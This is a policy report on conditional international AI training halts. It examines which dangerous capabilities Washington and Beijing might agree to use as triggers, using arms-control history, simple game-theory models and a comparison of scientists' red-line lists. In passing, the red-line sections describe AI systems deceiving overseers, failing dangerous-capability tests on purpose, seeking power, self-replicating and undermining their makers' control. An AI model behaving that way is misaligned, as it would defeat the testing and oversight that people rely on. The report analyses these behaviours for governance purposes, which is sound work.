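# Offensive cyber, persuasion and battlefield autonomy as triggers for an international AI halt

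## What is a conditional AI halt, and what is the mutual-fear test?

A conditional AI halt is an agreement between states to stop training the most advanced AI systems if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a system gaining a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, or official testers finding that a model has become too dangerous to develop further. Training continues until the trigger is met, whereas an immediate pause, which some campaigners want, would stop it whether or not anyone had yet seen a dangerous system.

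No such agreement is in force, and the American government has recently spoken against anything like it. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying earlier that month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

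A halt would stop frontier training runs, the computations that produce models at or beyond the current best in general ability. In a training run, developers pass enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. They count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP and a run some two thousand times larger as possible by 2030. A halt is thinkable because runs of this size need scarce chips, a very large building and a power supply that is hard to hide, so a treaty could concentrate on five to ten companies.

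### From trigger to stop

The clearest worked example is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed in Time in late 2024. The proposal built on a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists for "if-then commitments", promises that bind only once someone finds a red-line capability in a model. A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system should have or show, and it becomes a trigger when somebody attaches a halt to crossing it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) later set out the proposal as a set of provisions.

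Their treaty starts with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model is audited. Crossing it does not by itself stop development. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it. Earlier treaty proposals put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would make the threshold itself the trigger for a halt, because tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought of. Negotiators would also not have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous. The weakness of this approach is that a FLOP count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate each year as better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent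 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines a fixed cap on training with a technical body that can order a pause if monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, auditors would look for "unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control (a system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily stop), other malfunctions or malicious use. The proposal doesn't list specific capabilities, so the institutes would have to define what counts as unacceptable. According to the same review, the lists evaluators already use include offensive cyber skills and persuasion, alongside deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. Concern about battlefield autonomy comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, but it has also entered the red-line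 debate. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats lethal autonomous weapons, cyber-offensive capabilities and large-scale manipulation as candidate red lines.

The testing would take place during development, at intervals that the institutes approve, with partial or full access to the model's internal workings. Current science limits what these tests can show. Changing the wording of a prompt can change a result considerably, and the UK's institute has conceded that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer hard questions about biology without being able to help an amateur build a weapon.

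That matters because the wording is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause follows if the institutes determine that the model does pose one, which puts the burden on them. Many models could fall between these two standards, with nobody convinced either way. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* clearly puts the burden on developers. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings Chinese and Western researchers together.

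In the treaty, the network of institutes then declares whether the trigger has been met, but the review points out that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. China would have to accept American findings about American models, and the United States would have to accept Chinese findings about Chinese models. (In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five organisations that together did much of the same work.) If both governments fear a capability, each has some reason to report honestly. But a government that wants to keep a capability its testers have found has a conflict of interest in reporting it.

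The two versions of the proposal differ on what stops. In the Time version, signatories would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control. In the 2025 paper, they would pause only the model that the institutes had judged unacceptable, which is a much smaller concession if work on a related model can continue. Governments would enforce the stop at home and check on each other through chip-sale records, satellite images, patterns of power use and inspections. The treaty would "ideally" cover military models as well as civilian ones, so it might not stop work on the capabilities that armies want.

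The recommendations contain no terms for resuming. The Time article comes closer, proposing that a developer could build more general systems after showing a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they know how reactors fail. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where risk can be measured because there are historical data and known failure modes, neither of which AI has yet.

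Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a cap on training compute is already in place and asks what should lift it. A *relaxation condition* raises the cap by a step. A *termination condition* is a relaxation condition that ends the agreement permanently. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole agreement. Mostly they provide for a member that wants to leave early. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

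Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, training continues until someone makes the case for stopping, while under Finke's agreement the cap stays, at least for its term, until the parties accept a case for lifting it. A government that wants a particular capability will prefer the first arrangement, because training continues while there is doubt. Finke considers limiting capabilities directly, such as autonomous cyberattack, but prefers a compute cap for now, partly because states may disagree about which capabilities are too economically valuable to restrict. That disagreement is likely to be sharper over capabilities that are valuable to armies and intelligence services.

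### The mutual-fear test

A capability on a list of halt triggers passes the mutual-fear test if Washington and Beijing would each sincerely prefer that nobody had it, themselves included. The name is this report's shorthand, not an established term in diplomacy or arms control. A more exact version compares how each government ranks the possible outcomes, but this simpler one is enough to start with.

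The words "yourselves included" make the test hard to pass. Governments fear nearly every weapon in a rival's hands, but that has seldom stopped them from wanting it themselves. Any capability a government wants despite that fear is a prized capability and fails the test.

Loss of control seems to pass the mutual-fear test, because no government can aim a system that nobody controls. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the Party probably thinks such a system would come from an American company in a hurry. On this view, a deal needs mutual self-interest but does not need trust at the outset. The think tank also quotes a post in which China's state television calls for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", which is close to the mutual-fear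 test. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues more generally that rivals may cooperate on a technology when it carries risks that no single actor can manage alone.

The other three capabilities seem less likely to pass the test, because governments have uses for them. Intelligence services already carry out offensive cyber operations routinely. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that when Washington restricted Anthropic's most capable Mythos model, from a line that had found previously unknown software flaws, it let approved American users keep access. Propaganda offices and public-diplomacy services work to persuade people, so a government that fears a rival's persuasive AI would also have a use for its own. Battlefield autonomy would let a drone keep fighting after the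 enemy has jammed its link to the operator, and neither military would want to be the only one without it. These reasons are not conclusive, since a government might come to fear any of the three capabilities more than it wants it.

Two governments can also share a weaker fear that someone else will get a dangerous capability, which is easy to mistake for mutual fear. The Council on Foreign Relations sees a common American and Chinese interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, because a non-state actor might use one. That interest supports controls on who may obtain a model, but both governments can share it while each builds the model for itself.

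Passing the test does not guarantee a deal. An article for Australia's Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments understand that the most advanced AI is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting there first. A contributor to China-US Focus observes that shared worries, including loss of control, have rarely led to practical cooperation, because each side first asks whether a given step helps the other. Failing the test does not necessarily rule out a deal either, since states sometimes bargain away things they want. The capabilities that governments fear and those they want also overlap. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, links both persuasion and offensive cyber capabilities to loss of control. A government that removes them from the list of triggers in order to keep them may also be removing early signs of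 the loss of control it fears.

### Banning a use and halting the training

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, describes the appeal's aim as a set of prohibitions on what an AI system "may be built or used to do", which combines two very different kinds of prohibition.

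Leaders have so far found it easier to discuss limits on using AI than limits on developing it. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither made his own restraint depend on the other's. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that draw on AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither pledge stops a training run, so an army could still own a system able to choose targets unaided, promise that an officer will always choose them, and break that promise as soon as a war goes badly.

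A training halt takes away more capability, both dangerous and useful, because frontier training runs produce general ability. A model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities tends to grow with its skill at writing software, and developers cannot easily stop one and continue the other. A state that accepts cyber capability as a trigger for a training halt therefore stands to lose better cyber tools and whatever else the next generation of models would have brought, in medicine, industry or other fields.

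Policing how a model is used also requires extensive monitoring. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates three powers that authorities might need: restricting training, restricting post-training (the further refinement of a trained model) and restricting inference (running it). Once a dangerous model exists, restricting training matters less, and authorities have to rely on restricting inference. They then have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that never training it would be far easier.

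This is a particular problem for conditional halts. A capability trigger is met when some model already has the capability, and stopping later training runs does nothing about that model. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Trump claims a year or more, so the first model to meet a trigger would probably be American. If the trigger were loss of control, no one would want to keep that model, but if it were offensive cyber capability, the halt would leave the United States with a working cyber weapon and forbid China to build one. China would have little reason to sign unless the agreement also shelved the triggering model, or set the trigger low enough to be met before the model was worth keeping.

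## Do states give up only the weapons they fear?

The mutual-fear test assumes that governments renounce a capability only when they would rather nobody had it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank critical of arms control, is more pessimistic. It ridicules the idea that hostile opponents are "willing to limit the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It argues that the United States tends to keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped, because officials want to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, a treaty on a prized capability mainly restrains the side that complies.

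The Cold War fits neither view well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting missiles that each thought it needed to survive, and two of those treaties lasted about thirty years. Simple arithmetic shows how a state can want a weapon and still agree to limit it.

### When a ban is worth accepting

What follows is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A state is considering a ban on some capability. If it joins, it loses V, the value of its own use. It escapes A, the harm it would otherwise suffer from accidents or from third parties who obtained the capability. It also escapes R, the harm from its rival's use, provided the rival complies, which it believes will happen with probability p. So it accepts the ban if

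A + pR > V.

Suppose V is 10, R is 9 and A is 3. A state that thinks its rival is 50% likely to comply compares 3 + (0.5 × 9) = 7.5 with 10 and refuses. If it thinks compliance is 90% likely, the total rises to 3 + (0.9 × 9) = 11.1 and it accepts. The break-even probability is (10 − 3)/9, or about 78%. The state wants the capability just as much in both cases, but accepts in the second because it is more confident that its rival will comply.

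If A is 12, the state accepts even at p = 0, because having the capability would hurt it more than help it, whatever the rival did. If both governments are in this position, that is mutual fear in the strict sense. But if V were 13, with A and R back at 3 and 9, the state would lose more from the ban than it could gain, and it would refuse to sign even if it trusted its rival completely.

The state with V = 10 is in between. It would prefer a world in which nobody had the capability, since it would save 12 and lose 10, so on a loose reading the capability passes the mutual-fear test. But the state will not give it up while it doubts that its rival will do the same. It may also be tempted to join a halt and then build the capability in secret. It would then regain V and face A again, and with probability q the rival would find out and build the capability too, which would bring back R. Complying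 is better only if qR is greater than V − A, which again requires q to be above 0.78. A state for which A exceeds V gains nothing by cheating.

The model is heavily simplified. It puts security, prestige and accidents on one scale, and it treats each government as a single decision-maker, though a spy agency and a finance ministry would give V very different values. It counts pR as a gain from joining, which makes sense only if the rival would go ahead if this state refused. It holds V fixed, though a weapon may be worth much more to a state whose rival has one. It includes only one rival and one all-or-nothing decision. It also leaves out bargaining. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, which the strategist Thomas Schelling identified, between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best terms it can get. That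 wish can keep two governments from negotiating at all.

### Why inspectors are hard to let in

A state's confidence in its rival depends largely on what it can check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limits when arming wastes money that both sides could save (armed forces took about 2.2% of world output in 2016) and a state can always prove its good faith by allowing inspections.

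In their model one state may secretly arm, while the other watches and may respond by arming in turn or going to war. A deal gives the potential cheater a more generous settlement of whatever the two are quarrelling over, and the watcher withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. The potential cheater keeps to the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with the treatment a known cheater would get. λ is the chance that a secret programme produces the weapon within one period, and k is the cost of trying. On the left, S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the programme succeeds or because the watcher detects it first, with probability τ. δ discounts the future. If G or λ rises, τ must rise too, so every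 deal needs a minimum level of monitoring.

There is also a maximum level of access that a deal can allow. Inspectors who search a military base for a banned missile also see its air defences, stocks and weak points. Past some level of access, the inspecting state learns enough to gain more by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the deal. The inspected state knows this and refuses the inspections. If the minimum access a deal needs is higher than this maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

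Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

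The same trade-off determined which arms the great powers could limit between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to check the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could turn to war quickly, so checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors might find that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The powers agreed to no limits on armies or air forces.

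The model challenges the mutual-fear premise. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, states could agree to give up a weapon they wanted, however strong the temptation to cheat. Each side would see any cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, and meanwhile both would save the cost of the race.

That result depends on the rival being able to compensate the state for what it loses. Compensation is easy to imagine if the weapon is mainly a source of leverage in a dispute between the two. It's harder if a government also wants the capability against other countries, or if the same technology enriches its economy. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this problem in a footnote. The interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easy to police, but it would have sacrificed the civilian benefits of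 cars and lorries, a kind of loss the model does not capture. A halt to frontier training runs has a similar flaw, since it would sacrifice the next model's civilian benefits along with its military ones.

### Weapons that states did give up

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review attempts at restraint from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They attribute success to the desirability and feasibility of control. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political or military stability. Feasibility depends on whether states can draw a clear line, comply with it and see whether others comply, and on how many countries must join.

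In their account, whether states give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but they are also decisive, and the states that have them have kept them. Gas has some military value too, because the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing. Most states have given it up anyway, partly because they expect an enemy to reply in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it.

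The agreements in this table come from their review and from Coe and Vaynman's account of monitoring. The third column lists what each agreement did not restrict.

| Agreement | What states gave up | What they kept | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making, stockpiling and using biological weapons | All their other weapons | No inspections; complaints go to the UN Security Council |
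| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | "Dazzlers" that blind temporarily | No formal system |
| SALT I, 1972 | New launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | Existing missiles, and new submarine launchers as replacements | Satellites and other national means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Large-scale defences against missiles | A limited defence, and the missiles themselves | Satellites and other national means |
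| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Longer-range missiles, and those on ships and aircraft | On-site inspections |

Biological weapons fit the mutual-fear premise fairly well. Pathogens act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, so a state with nuclear weapons had little use for them and some reason to fear them. Blinding lasers fit it less well. Scharre and Lamberth think they would have had military value, but the protocol banning them is narrow. Armies can still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily in combat, so they gave up little. Both agreements have mostly held without inspectors. The worst breach was by the Soviet Union, which joined the biological convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme until the country's last years.

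Both superpowers valued their nuclear missiles and wanted to keep them. The missile treaties were possible partly because they took away so little. SALT I stopped each side from adding land-based launchers but left its deterrent in place, so each gave up only the value of its next missiles, which was much smaller than the value of its arsenal. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden warhead would change the balance less. A training halt would also remove only the next increment, since governments would keep the models they already have. But nobody can predict how large the next increment in AI will be, whereas the effect of another hundred missile silos was fairly predictable.

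The superpowers could also see what they were limiting. Negotiations for a freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded a few years later, after satellites had become good enough to count silos. Mobile missiles were harder to monitor. American negotiators on the INF Treaty proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would be able to walk around American factories. The later plan allowed close inspection at a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a related device, which used neutron emissions to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside.

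It also mattered that only two countries had to agree, and that the limits covered what they built and deployed in peacetime. Rules about how to use a weapon in war have a much worse record. Several treaties required submarines to warn merchant ships before attacking, which a submarine could hardly do without surfacing and exposing itself to ramming or gunfire. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

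The mutual-fear premise is partly right if the shared fear was of the arms race and of war by miscalculation more than of any particular missile. Scharre and Lamberth list strategic stability as the motive for both the ABM and INF treaties, and in the illustration such a fear would make A larger. But fear was not the only motive. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration pursued more than one of three aims in the ABM negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Coe and Vaynman summarise his work as showing that Washington favoured limits where the Soviet Union was ahead. A state can therefore accept a limit on something it values because its rival will lose more.

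These agreements didn't survive the arrival of other powers. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because of worries about North Korea and Iran. Russia complained from 2007 that the INF Treaty did not bind China and later tested missiles that the treaty prohibited, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would also start with two dominant countries and come under the same strain if a third caught up.

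### Is superintelligence easier to control than AI in general?

AI lacks most of the features that made the missile treaties checkable. A missile with clever software can look the same as one without it, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could update the software as soon as the inspectors had left. Fujimoto and Benz know of no physical measurement for AI that would do what the neutron detector did for the SS-20.

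Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, may nevertheless be an exception. People who want America to race for it assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if this is true, a rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack the data centres first. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a catastrophe for its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could seize power at home.

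On this reasoning, each state would rather nobody raced and will race only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap the last two numbers, so the order here follows the written definition.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back, so Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

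Another of their examples shows that fear of losing control is not enough to make a state hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence would lead to a loss of control that threatened human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to the same loss of control or to Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. An agreement that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision. So even when both governments fear a weapon, giving it up can require some confidence that the rival will do the same.

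Katzke and Futerman explain why agreement on superintelligence might be possible by drawing on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how the civilian uses of a military technology affect cooperation between states. Control is easiest when inspectors can tell the military version from the civilian one and when the economy and the armed forces do not yet use the technology widely. AI in general does badly on both counts, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for it to fail. They argue that a superintelligence project would do well on both, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because nobody would depend on the system before it existed.

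The weak point is the payoff of 2 for a state that races alone. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A government might well assign the higher payoff if it trusted its engineers to control the system and expected its rival to notice too late. The decisive advantage that makes the race so dangerous would also make a secret success uniquely rewarding, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a bigger reward for cheating requires closer monitoring. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the advantage is worth having only if the system's makers keep control of it. But they take no position on how likely that is, except to argue that a race makes it less likely. Their case for cooperation is therefore much stronger for readers who already think superintelligence would be hard to control.

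The claim about visibility also needs qualifying. Katzke and Futerman concede that a superintelligence project could be harder to spot if training were spread over many sites or used methods that need less computation. Their paper also leaves a second problem unresolved. The companies that train the largest models also sell them, and satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether a training run there is meant to produce a coding assistant or something close to superintelligence. To be safe, a treaty would have to stop both, and the economic losses would be much like those of the ban on motor vehicles.

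Fujimoto and Benz raise a different objection, that attention to superintelligence may leave the immediate problems of military AI unaddressed. Katzke and Futerman would handle autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare through separate agreements, because they think a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable. Those agreements would have to limit capabilities that armies and intelligence services already want, and inspectors would have no enormous data centre to look for.

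## What do scientists' red-line lists contain?

A treaty on those capabilities would need a written list of what it forbids, and scientists have already drafted several. One is the consensus statement from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI is not an independent source, since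 it helped organise the meeting, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

### The five Beijing lines

The first red line on the IDAIS list is autonomous replication or improvement. The signatories would forbid any AI that could reproduce or upgrade itself unless people had explicitly approved the step and helped with it. The ban covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the rule requires both approval and assistance, a model that designed its successor with a manager's approval but no human help would cross this red line.

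The rule on power seeking is that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Because the rule covers actions, testers could establish a breach only after a system had acted, either in a test or in real use. The signatories did not say how to measure "unduly".

The red line on weapons covers any system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that would violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. An "actor" could be a terrorist cell or a government weapons laboratory.

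The red line on cyberattacks prohibits any system that could, without human direction, carry out attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It would not cover a hacking tool that an officer directed at each step, and it probably would not cover a system that copied secrets but damaged nothing. However, the signatories made no exception for a state's own cyber forces.

The deception line forbids only systems that can consistently mislead "its designers or regulators" about how likely or able they are to cross one of the other four lines. A model that lied to customers, voters or a foreign army would not breach it. The line protects the rest of the list, because a test for a dangerous ability is of little use if the model can fail it on purpose. However, what counts as deceiving an overseer is harder to settle in practice than in theory.

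Neither persuasion nor battlefield autonomy is on the Beijing list. A drone that chose its own targets would cross none of the five red lines, and a chatbot that could swing an election would cross one only if it was trying to increase its own influence. In the first IDAIS statement, from 2023, the scientists warned that frontier systems "produce compelling misinformation", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, but that concern did not become a red line in Beijing. The signatories called their list "non-exhaustive", so the omissions do not mean they found persuasion and autonomous weapons safe.

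The signatories of the Beijing statement wanted governments to register large models and training runs immediately, and to admit AI products to global markets only from countries whose rules met a common standard. These measures were meant to keep any system that breached a line from being built or released. The signatories did not propose a general halt, in which every laboratory would stop training because one laboratory's model had crossed a line. That idea comes from the treaty proposals.

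### What IDAIS added and dropped

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, keeps the Beijing red lines by reference and addresses how to enforce them. It introduces early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Developers would do only limited testing until a model crossed a threshold, and would then have to produce a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. That comes close to a conditional halt for a single model, with the burden of proof on the developer. The signatories also asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their rivalry over capabilities. Such cooperation is easier to imagine on self-replication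 than on cyberattack, which is part of the rivalry.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on deception. IDAIS's summary reports growing evidence that existing systems are able and inclined to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. The scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, describes these as behavioural red lines, whereas three of the five Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do. Governments should find a ban on behaviour easier to accept, because they could keep a system capable of the banned behaviour as long as it did not misbehave. But such a ban works less well as a trigger for a halt, since the system has to misbehave first.

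The London statement of April 2026 covers cyberattack and the misuse of biology, and the threat throughout is "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news page from an AI institute at Tsinghua University, prints the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories thought frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to obtain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They did not restate the Beijing red lines, and they mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the risks ahead.

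The signatories did propose triggers. Governments and developers would agree on "frontier cyber capability thresholds that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and a legal compact would make these binding. The thresholds would delay a model's release but would not stop its training, and the delay could be temporary. The signatories thought delay mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. During the delay, the government of the country that built the model could still use it.

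The two language versions also define non-state actors differently in a footnote. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation, which seems to exclude a private hacking firm under contract to a ministry. The scientists had said in Beijing that no AI system should have the ability, but in London they mainly wanted to keep it from people outside government. This reflects only the weaker shared fear, that a dangerous capability will reach someone else. One meeting on attacks by outsiders doesn't show that IDAIS has given up its other lines, but its most recent statement would require much less of states than its first list.

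### The other lists

The *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* (Global Call for AI Red Lines) endorses no specific line but gives ten examples. Six are limits on how people use AI, including for autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and persuasion beyond the level of human experts. The other four are limits on what AI systems do: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and continuing to run when people can no longer control or switch them off.

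These examples differ in what they would prohibit. For cyber, the campaigners would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so an agency that kept such an agent under control would comply. For lethal weapons and persuasion, they would prohibit deployment or use. Only the lines on self-replication and on systems that cannot be shut down would forbid development itself. The wording is therefore strictest on loss of control, where a government would give up the least by agreeing, though the campaigners may not have intended this.

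The Athens meeting, held in London in December 2025, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their concerns into seven domains and warns that the specific lines do not represent full consensus. In the domain of cyber-offensive capability, participants counted the autonomous discovery of unknown software flaws as an unacceptable risk, but neither of the two red lines in that domain forbids it. One would ban models capable of hidden coded communication, and the other would keep unaudited models away from sensitive data and infrastructure. Highly persuasive systems would be "barred from public release", which again leaves a government free to keep one. Participants came closest to a conditional halt when they considered loss of control, suggesting thresholds, "yet to be defined", that could justify slowing or stopping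 development.

The Global Call's organisers report that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop they held: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They see this as a sign of convergence, but the evidence is weak because the Athens meeting was one of those workshops and the organisations behind the campaign helped choose the participants and topics.

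Two more lists, both published in July 2025, are for companies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under loss of control, it includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power seeking. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the other list as part of a risk framework with Concordia AI. According to Concordia AI, the framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The laboratory tested 18 leading models against them.

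| Entry | IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | IDAIS London, 2026 | Global Call, 2025 | Athens meeting, 2025 | EU Code, 2025 | Shanghai framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes |
| Power seeking | Yes | No | No | In part | Under loss of control | No |
| Deception of overseers | Yes | No | No | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical |
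| Self-improvement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes |
| Offensive cyber | Yes | By non-state actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Battlefield autonomy | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

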